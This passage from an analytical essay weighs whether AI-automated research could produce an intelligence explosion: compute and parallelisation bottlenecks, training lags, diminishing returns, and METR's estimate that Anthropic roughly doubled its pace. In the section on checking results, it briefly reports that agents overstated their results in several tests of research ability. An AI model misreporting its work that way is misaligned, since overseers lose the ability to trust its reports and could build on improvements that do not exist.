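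As σ approaches 1, this becomes Greenblatt's formula. When σ is below 1, the speed-up from adding labour alone has a ceiling. When σ is zero, the scarcer input alone determines the speed, so adding researchers without adding chips doesn't make research faster. The table shows the speed-up from increasing labour while compute stays fixed.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
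|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 13 | 45 | none |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 11 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows are almost the same for a tenfold increase in labour but very different for a thousandfold one. Data from today's modest speed-ups can therefore rule out the lowest rows but provide little evidence about whether there is a ceiling at higher speed-ups.

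The first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI laboratories, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), used data on research compute and wages and was also inconclusive. If laboratories can easily replace people with chips, they should buy many more chips per researcher when computing becomes cheaper relative to wages. In the basic version of the estimate, labour and compute were strong substitutes, which would allow progress to accelerate without a compute bottleneck. A second version, which accounted for the growing amount of compute that frontier experiments need, put σ at about zero. The estimate therefore depends on an assumption about the same question, the size of experiments.

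Recent events are evidence against a σ of zero. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in its training compute. However, Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) uses Greenblatt's formula to attribute more of the speedup to R&D compute. Davidson still finds it plausible that compute could limit progress to several times its present speed. He considers his overall evidence for an intelligence explosion moderate and says that it "could still go either way."

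AI researchers might also get more out of each experiment. Forethought suggests that they could find bugs before a run starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on methods that need little compute, such as better prompts and tools. These savings are plausible, but Owen and Bye's test showed that current agents don't reliably make them.

Laboratories also cannot count on solving this problem by buying more chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing power adds about a year to the time needed to build it. Laboratories might still increase training compute fivefold each year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips, but that would leave a smaller share for experiments that improve training methods.

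### Other things that can run short

A similar limit applies to any step that only people can do. Suppose people do 10% of the work on each improvement, and their part can't overlap with the rest. Even if AI did the other 90% instantly, research could be at most ten times as fast. Running more copies would not change this, but a more capable model that reduced the human share to 2% would raise the limit to fifty times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates these effects in its equations. Cheaper AI labour increases the amount of work on tasks that AI can already do, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks left to people. By design, the equations leave out compute bottlenecks, so they cover only part of the problem.

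*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that training data could also be a bottleneck. This matters particularly for reinforcement learning on web tasks, where a better training method is of little use if the laboratory has run out of tasks that are hard enough and have reliable verifiers. Agents would have to improve at building environments about as fast as they improved at everything else, or this step would slow the rest of the loop.

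Extra researchers may also get in each other's way. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds progress up by the same factor however many there are. The economist Phil Trammell considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). His example is a robot factory, which no number of engineers could make twice as productive within ten minutes, because they would have to identify improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over.

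Trammell adds a limit to the standard model that depends on how well researchers can divide up their work and combine the results. There are three possible outcomes:

- If ways of working in parallel improve at least as fast as the amount of research effort grows, the usual result holds.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology itself, there is still an explosion, but it takes longer.
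- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

An *r* below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed hardware in his model, but an *r* above 1 no longer guarantees one.

Automated researchers have an advantage here, because a new copy starts with everything the others know and doesn't need years of training. But copies also tend to make the same choices, as Chen and colleagues' agents did when they worked on sycophancy. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period, to see when adding more stops helping. Nobody seems to have good data on this yet, although it would be much cheaper to collect than most of the evidence in this debate.

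### Waiting for training runs and long tasks

Training a new leading model takes about three months. If that never changes, a laboratory can train only four successive generations a year, however many researchers it has. Forethought argues that the laboratory can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs. For example, if training becomes 30 times as efficient, the laboratory can finish a run in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model.

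With this approach, each gain contributes less to capability. Suppose the first run takes three months and each one after that takes 80% as long as the last. Ten runs then take about 13 months instead of 30, and the tenth takes 12 days. But every generation has to use a 25% gain in efficiency just to train a model of the same size in the shorter time. This would delay an explosion more than prevent one, provided efficiency keeps improving quickly.

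OpenAI's long reuse of GPT-4o suggests that many improvements don't need a complete new training run. Agents could also build better tools around an existing model. Such changes can arrive within days, though it isn't clear how much progress they could bring without new pretraining.

Reinforcement learning on long tasks has a delay of its own. If one attempt uses a million tokens and the model writes 100 tokens a second, the attempt takes nearly three hours. If training needs 1,000 steps, and each step has to wait for attempts by the updated model, the run takes almost four months. More chips allow more attempts per step but don't make any single attempt faster. To shorten the run, developers can use faster chips or take fewer steps. They can also start new attempts before the old ones finish, but then the model learns partly from attempts by an outdated version of itself.

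Tasks in the outside world can take much longer, since an agent may wait days for a reply or months for the outcome of a plan. Laboratories can avoid much of this delay by training on shorter tasks or in simulations. They can also run thousands of long tasks at once, but the first results take just as long.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that, for technology in general, a fixed lag between research and results would delay fast progress but not prevent it. This is true of a lag that happens once. If every cycle of the feedback loop includes a three-month wait, progress can still accelerate, because each cycle can bring a larger gain than the last. But no cycle can take less than three months, so outsiders have at least that long to respond between one generation and the next.

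Checking the results can also take time. *What Improves, Who Drives It* lists rising validation costs as a possible limit on growth. If agents overstate their results, as they did in several tests of research ability, a laboratory that skips the checks could build the next model on improvements that don't exist.

### Running out of easy ideas

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A summary of his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* gives the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The industry has needed far more researchers over time to maintain that pace.

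But the same example shows that acceleration is possible even when ideas get much harder to find. Forethought cites estimates of *r* of about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI. Both may be somewhat too high, but even half of either would be well above 1. Each improvement took more work than the last, but the improvements were large compared with the extra work. The definition of *r* therefore already accounts for Thorstad's observation, and whether that observation prevents an explosion depends on the value of *r*.

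Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a boost to researchers' speed has to keep growing to sustain a faster pace of progress, because each new idea takes more work than the last. With fixed compute, Greenblatt's exponents and an *r* of 1.2, labour would have to grow almost threefold for every doubling of efficiency. A single large improvement in AI researchers would therefore produce a burst of progress that faded unless better models kept adding to it.

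Fixed hardware could make this worse. In the past, each increase in computing power made new kinds of algorithm worth trying, and researchers could make the easy improvements at each new scale. Without more chips, they would have to keep searching at a scale where others had already looked.

Eventually *r* must fall to zero, since there is some limit to what a given set of chips can do. Forethought thinks this limit is probably far above human level, because people were merely the first animals on Earth able to do science, and AI training already takes far more computation than a human brain seems to use as a person grows up. This is a good argument that much better software is possible, but weaker evidence that researchers can find it quickly, because *r* could drop below 1 long before they reach the limit.

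### Months or years

Patel expects AI that can do machine-learning research to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, or about six years' worth. Forethought guesses that leading systems have recently become about 30 times as capable each year, counting better software, better chips and higher spending. At that rate, six years of progress is about 30 doublings. If the first doubling takes one month, all 30 would take about nine months when *r* is 1.2, two and a half years when it is 1, and 79 years when it is 0.8.

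Getting the first doubling down to one month is itself demanding. Cutting it from six months to one would require software progress to become six times as fast. In Greenblatt's formula, that takes about 26 times the labour with the same R&D compute. If σ is 0.8, it takes about 70 times, and if σ is 0.5, no amount of labour is enough. If the first doubling takes three months instead of one, all the times in the table triple, and even with an *r* of 1.2 the whole climb takes more than two years.

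The later doublings are even more demanding. With an *r* of 1.2, the thirtieth takes about one day, roughly 170 times as fast as the six-month pace. If that doubling depends on a new model, its experiments, training and checks all have to fit into a day. People would have to do less than 1% of the work on each improvement if the rest has to wait for them. Compute would have to allow speeds above 24 times the original, which is the ceiling when σ is 0.8. And *r* would have to stay above 1 throughout a roughly billionfold improvement in software, which is much further than any published estimate can show.

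If the first doubling took a month, five doublings, or about one year's worth of recent progress, would take between four and about seven months for any *r* from 0.8 to 1.2. Progress could therefore be very fast for a year even if the loop didn't accelerate. Whether that would count as a hard takeoff depends on how far above human level five doublings would take a model, which none of these equations predict.

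## What has been measured since 2024, and what caused it

AI progress has sped up at least once since 2024, and perhaps twice. The industry's best models began to improve faster in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025, and METR thinks AI's help with the research is now the main reason. Only the speed-up at Anthropic could be evidence for the feedback loop, because the models of 2024 were too weak to do much research.

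### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. To choose between them, it fitted each curve to the data up to some date, predicted the next six months of scores, then moved the date forward and repeated the process.

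On every measure except WeirdML, a single straight line predicted badly. The best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the ECI, Epoch AI puts the recent pace at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well as a single change of pace, so the data can't distinguish between the two. The timing is uncertain too. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration of the ECI to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1, and a 40% acceleration of the time horizon to October. Either the April date is too early or something other than o1 contributed. Laboratories were also letting models use more computing power per answer at about that time.

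WeirdML showed no acceleration. In this test, a model gets five chances to submit working code and has no outside tools, and laboratories haven't aimed much of their reinforcement learning at that kind of task. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. This is what one would expect if reinforcement learning mostly improves the skills it is used to train. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

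### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A small METR team worked inside Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, for about as many hours as two and a half full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Donations fund METR's work, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

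The main public evidence is the AECI. Anthropic's scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other versions of the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thought this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

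METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, or roughly 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8).

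This is still mostly people working faster with AI. METR found that AI couldn't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check that either. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very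 unsure about it.

There are some reasons to question METR's independence. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. But METR published a higher figure than Anthropic's own, which an evaluator trying to please the company would hardly have done.

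### What Anthropic had said

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

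The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. Cotra explains that the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation could plausibly be the reason. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in its amended securities filing of November 10 that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

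METR had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but it did so because of other evidence.

Most outside forecasts were lower than METR's estimate. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised by the result, since the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier.

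### How much faster the researchers are

As in Greenblatt's formula, doubling overall progress takes a much larger boost to the researchers. Cotra estimates the amount in three steps:

1. For overall progress to double, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3, since METR's figures are uncertain.
2. If labour and compute matter about equally in finding better algorithms, the boost to labour has to be the square of that, or about 4 to 9.
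3. After months of faster progress, the remaining ideas are harder to find, so the boost now has to be maybe about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12, which fits well. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 but no longer trusts the results. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more and more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too small. It was also hard to time people who ran several agents at once.

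The amount of code that Anthropic produces offers another way to estimate the boost. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors each merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. A METR researcher worked out what this would mean if coding had taken half of a researcher's time and AI had done nothing for the other half. In the simplest economic model,

boost to the researcher = (increase in code)^0.5 = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

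The boost to the whole job comes out between 2.7 and 3 times whether more code is a good or a poor substitute for the rest of the work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would spend less of their time coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times the code. If it is a good substitute, they would spend more of their time coding, and AI would need to make it only about five times as fast.

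The main weakness of this estimate is its assumption that the new code is worth as much as the old. AI tends to write more lines for the same purpose, and people ask it for things they would never have bothered to write by hand. If only half the code counts, the boost is 2. The METR researcher's central estimate of the boost was about 2.5, but a colleague thought the real increase in code might be only 2.5 times, which would make the boost about 1.6.

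In Greenblatt's production formula, even the full 2.8 doesn't double progress. It makes software progress about 1.8 times as fast and overall progress about 1.5 times as fast.

More recent figures are far higher. Infobae reported in October 2026, from an Anthropic securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The square root of 45 is about 6.7, which is closer to Cotra's estimate. But for an increase this large, the estimated boost depends on how well code substitutes for other work. The two assumptions that gave almost equal results for an eightfold increase now give boosts of about 4 and 12. The two figures for code output may not count code in quite the same way, but such a steep rise within months suggests that engineers have started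 to let agents write much more code of modest value.

Anthropic has also tried to measure research directly. In September it used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of the company's research by mid-2027 and has automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. Even if Claude did that 26% instantly, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast if the rest took as long as before. Most of a tenfold speedup would have to come from AI's help with work that people still lead.

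The available figures for OpenAI are about spending. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) cites a company chart showing that a researcher at the 90th percentile of AI use reached about $7,500 worth of tokens a day in mid-August, double the amount five weeks earlier. If those are customer prices and the real cost is a tenth as much, OpenAI was spending $750 a day on that researcher, and four more doublings would bring that to $12,000. Such spending suggests that OpenAI finds the models very useful, but it can't keep doubling every five weeks for long.

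These estimates are rough, but they are consistent with a boost that was fairly modest in the spring and much larger by the autumn. It is therefore hard to attribute all of a speed-up that began in October 2025 to AI.

### Rival explanations

Several other changes could have contributed, and they predict different things.

| Possible cause | What should happen next | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
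| AI's help with research | The pace keeps rising at every laboratory that relies heavily on AI | Researchers' speed with older and newer models |
| Large-scale reinforcement learning, adopted late | Anthropic's pace levels off, and OpenAI shows no second speed-up | Compute spent on reinforcement learning each month |
| More R&D compute | The pace rises and falls with the supply of chips for experiments | R&D compute each month |
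| A larger model | One jump, then a return to a slower pace | Training compute for each model |
| Tuning to benchmarks | Little speed-up on tests that nobody could train for | Scores on new, private tests |

Anthropic has most of these data, and METR saw some of them. More than one cause may be at work.

### Reinforcement learning that arrived late

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that the acceleration of 2024 was specific to OpenAI. OpenAI's reasoning models improved about twice as fast as its earlier models and overtook everyone else's, so for a while the industry's trend was OpenAI's trend. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year, but they had one of about the same size in late 2025, with a roughly straight trend line before and after it.

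Each company seems to have doubled its pace of improvement only once. If AI agents had caused a second doubling on top of the one in 2024, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as they did before reasoning models. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning may have caused the doubling at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with Anthropic adopting it later.

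AI companies' combined revenue can start growing faster because a faster-growing company takes the lead. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this increase in the growth rate came from Anthropic's growing share of the total, and would have happened even if neither company's own growth had sped up.

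METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation fairly well. The earlier period in METR's comparison starts in March 2024, about six months before the first reasoning models. At Epoch AI's rates of 6 and then 14 points a year, growth over that period would average about 11.5 points a year. If the industry then continued at 14, growth would appear to have sped up by a factor of 1.2 without any new cause. The calculation is crude, because the AECI and the ECI are separate scales and METR fitted lines instead of taking averages. But the gap between 1.2 and 1.4 is small, and both figures have a wide margin of error.

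Two facts count against this explanation. A passage quoted by Mowshowitz shows that Anthropic gave METR data on reinforcement learning and on training compute in each domain, so METR was in a good position to notice a sudden expansion of reinforcement learning. Anthropic had also released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its pace changed. Neither fact rules the explanation out, because Anthropic could have moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing total compute any faster, or found much better training tasks.

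Late reinforcement learning therefore seems a good explanation for the start of the speed-up, a period for which METR also suspects causes other than AI. It is a less convincing explanation for the pace in autumn 2026. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning already takes up so much of training compute that its share can't double again, in which case its effect should be fading by now. The best test would be OpenAI's progress during 2026. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on AI, and OpenAI had its reinforcement learning speed-up two years ago, so a second speed-up there would be hard to explain without AI's help.

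### More compute and more people

Tadepalli, who also uses Greenblatt's formula, argues that growth in R&D compute explains enough of Anthropic's acceleration that AI accounts for less than half of it. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't resolve the question, because a laboratory can spend much more on experiments without its main training runs growing any faster.

Software progress has to be about 2.5 times as fast to double overall progress. By the formula, R&D compute would account for half of that increase, on a multiplicative scale, if Anthropic had about 2.8 times as much of it as the earlier trend would have given. If compute matters less than Greenblatt's main estimate assumes, with an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.45, the figure rises to 4.6. Growth at the earlier rate wouldn't be enough, since the trend already includes it. A company whose revenue grows tenfold a year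 could plausibly have bought that much more compute, but its total chip supply doesn't show how many chips it used for experiments.

Hiring may also have helped. METR quoted 11 of Anthropic's researchers, and dprkay points out that two of them mentioned hiring. One considered it the most important factor, and the other put it in the top two. A third preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

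If Anthropic can double its pace by adding chips and staff, it can presumably do so again while it has the money, whether or not AI does the research. But buying chips doesn't create the kind of feedback loop that could produce a hard takeoff within months, because new data centres take too long to build.

### A larger model

The unreleased models whose scores METR published continue the steeper climb after Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mythos belongs to a new class of models larger than Anthropic's Opus models, and a larger model should raise scores once, after which progress would return to its old pace. That explanation is reasonable for the public models alone, as Mowshowitz accepts, but it does not fit the unreleased ones.

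A jump could still explain part of the change. dprkay redrew METR's graph several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fitted the data well. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to benefit from a new model gave 1.69. On this view, progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has reached twice the old pace only recently. The code figures for the spring also imply about 1.5, but neither estimate is precise enough to count as confirmation.

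The Opus models have been improving even faster than the Mythos ones, at about 35 points a year compared with 27 to 29. That can't last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. A likely reason is that Anthropic now trains its smaller models on the output of Mythos, which gives them a temporary boost as they catch up.

The main difficulty for this explanation is again METR's finding about training compute, because a much larger model should have appeared in the data as an unusually large training run. But dprkay suggests that Mythos may have been on the company's normal compute trend, while the Opus models released around the same time were well below it.

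### Benchmarks, and the work they miss

Anthropic's models might also have improved more on tests than in usefulness. Anthropic's choice of benchmarks can't fully explain the change of pace, since nostalgebraist finds the same change in Epoch AI's ordinary ECI. But the ECI also relies on well-known benchmarks, which any developer can train for. METR adds that models now get close to full marks on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes the newest scores less informative.

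In November, METR tried to measure more of what benchmarks miss. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the tasks now include much longer ones and more that require judgement. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgement than at coding.

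In one task, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI. METR's staff, who do this for a living, didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Similarly, in InnovationEval, agents failed to come up with a training method as good as a recent human one.

METR's estimate that progress has doubled applies only to well-specified tasks, and the new results are a good reason not to extend it to other tasks. But the results don't show that judgement is improving slowly, because a single round of testing measures only how good models are now. METR would have to repeat the same tasks on later models to measure how fast judgement is improving.

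### A doubled pace and a rising one

METR estimated one rate for each of two periods, so its result is evidence that the pace went up, but not that it is still going up. METR would have found the same thing if Anthropic moved from one steady rate to a faster one in late 2025.

Splitting the past year in half wouldn't help much. Each half would contain about half as many models over half as much time, so its slope estimate would be nearly three times as uncertain. The confidence interval for the full year already runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR could hardly have distinguished a year at a constant 1.9 from one that began at 1.5 and ended at 2.5.

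The distinction greatly affects what happens next. The table measures progress in years at the old rate and starts from twice that rate in October 2026. Six years' worth is the amount Patel expects automated research to fit into one year.

| Pace after October 2026 | Progress in the first year | Time needed for six years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at twice the old rate | 2 years | 3 years |
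| Doubles every year | 2.9 years | 19 months |
| Doubles every six months | 4.3 years | 14 months |
| Doubles every three months | 10.8 years | 10 months |

A steady doubled pace is already very fast. As dprkay notes, a straight line on the AECI corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, so a line twice as steep makes time horizons double in half the time. But six years of progress in three years is not a hard takeoff by the usual definitions. To fit six years of progress into less than one year, the pace would have to keep doubling about every four months or faster.

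Cotra takes seriously the possibility that each improvement in AI will speed up researchers further. If it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that AI caused most of the recent speed-up and that its effect will keep growing. If late reinforcement learning, extra chips or a larger model caused half of the speed-up, the boost from AI has been smaller and the extrapolation starts from a lower point.

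The timing of AI's contribution matters as well as its size. The AI Futures Project's model predicts a superhuman AI researcher in about February 2027 if AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also require the factor to have been 1.2 in May, the date moves later, because growth in the model would otherwise usually be even faster. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months would still be strong evidence of continuing acceleration, but it would also mean that AI had contributed little to Anthropic's faster progress over the winter, when the scores were already climbing.

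The next year of scores should make it clearer whether the pace of progress is increasing. On METR's graph, the AECI has been rising by about 29 points a year. By October 2027, it will have risen by about another 29 points if the pace holds steady, 42 if the pace is doubling every year, and 63 if it is doubling every six months.
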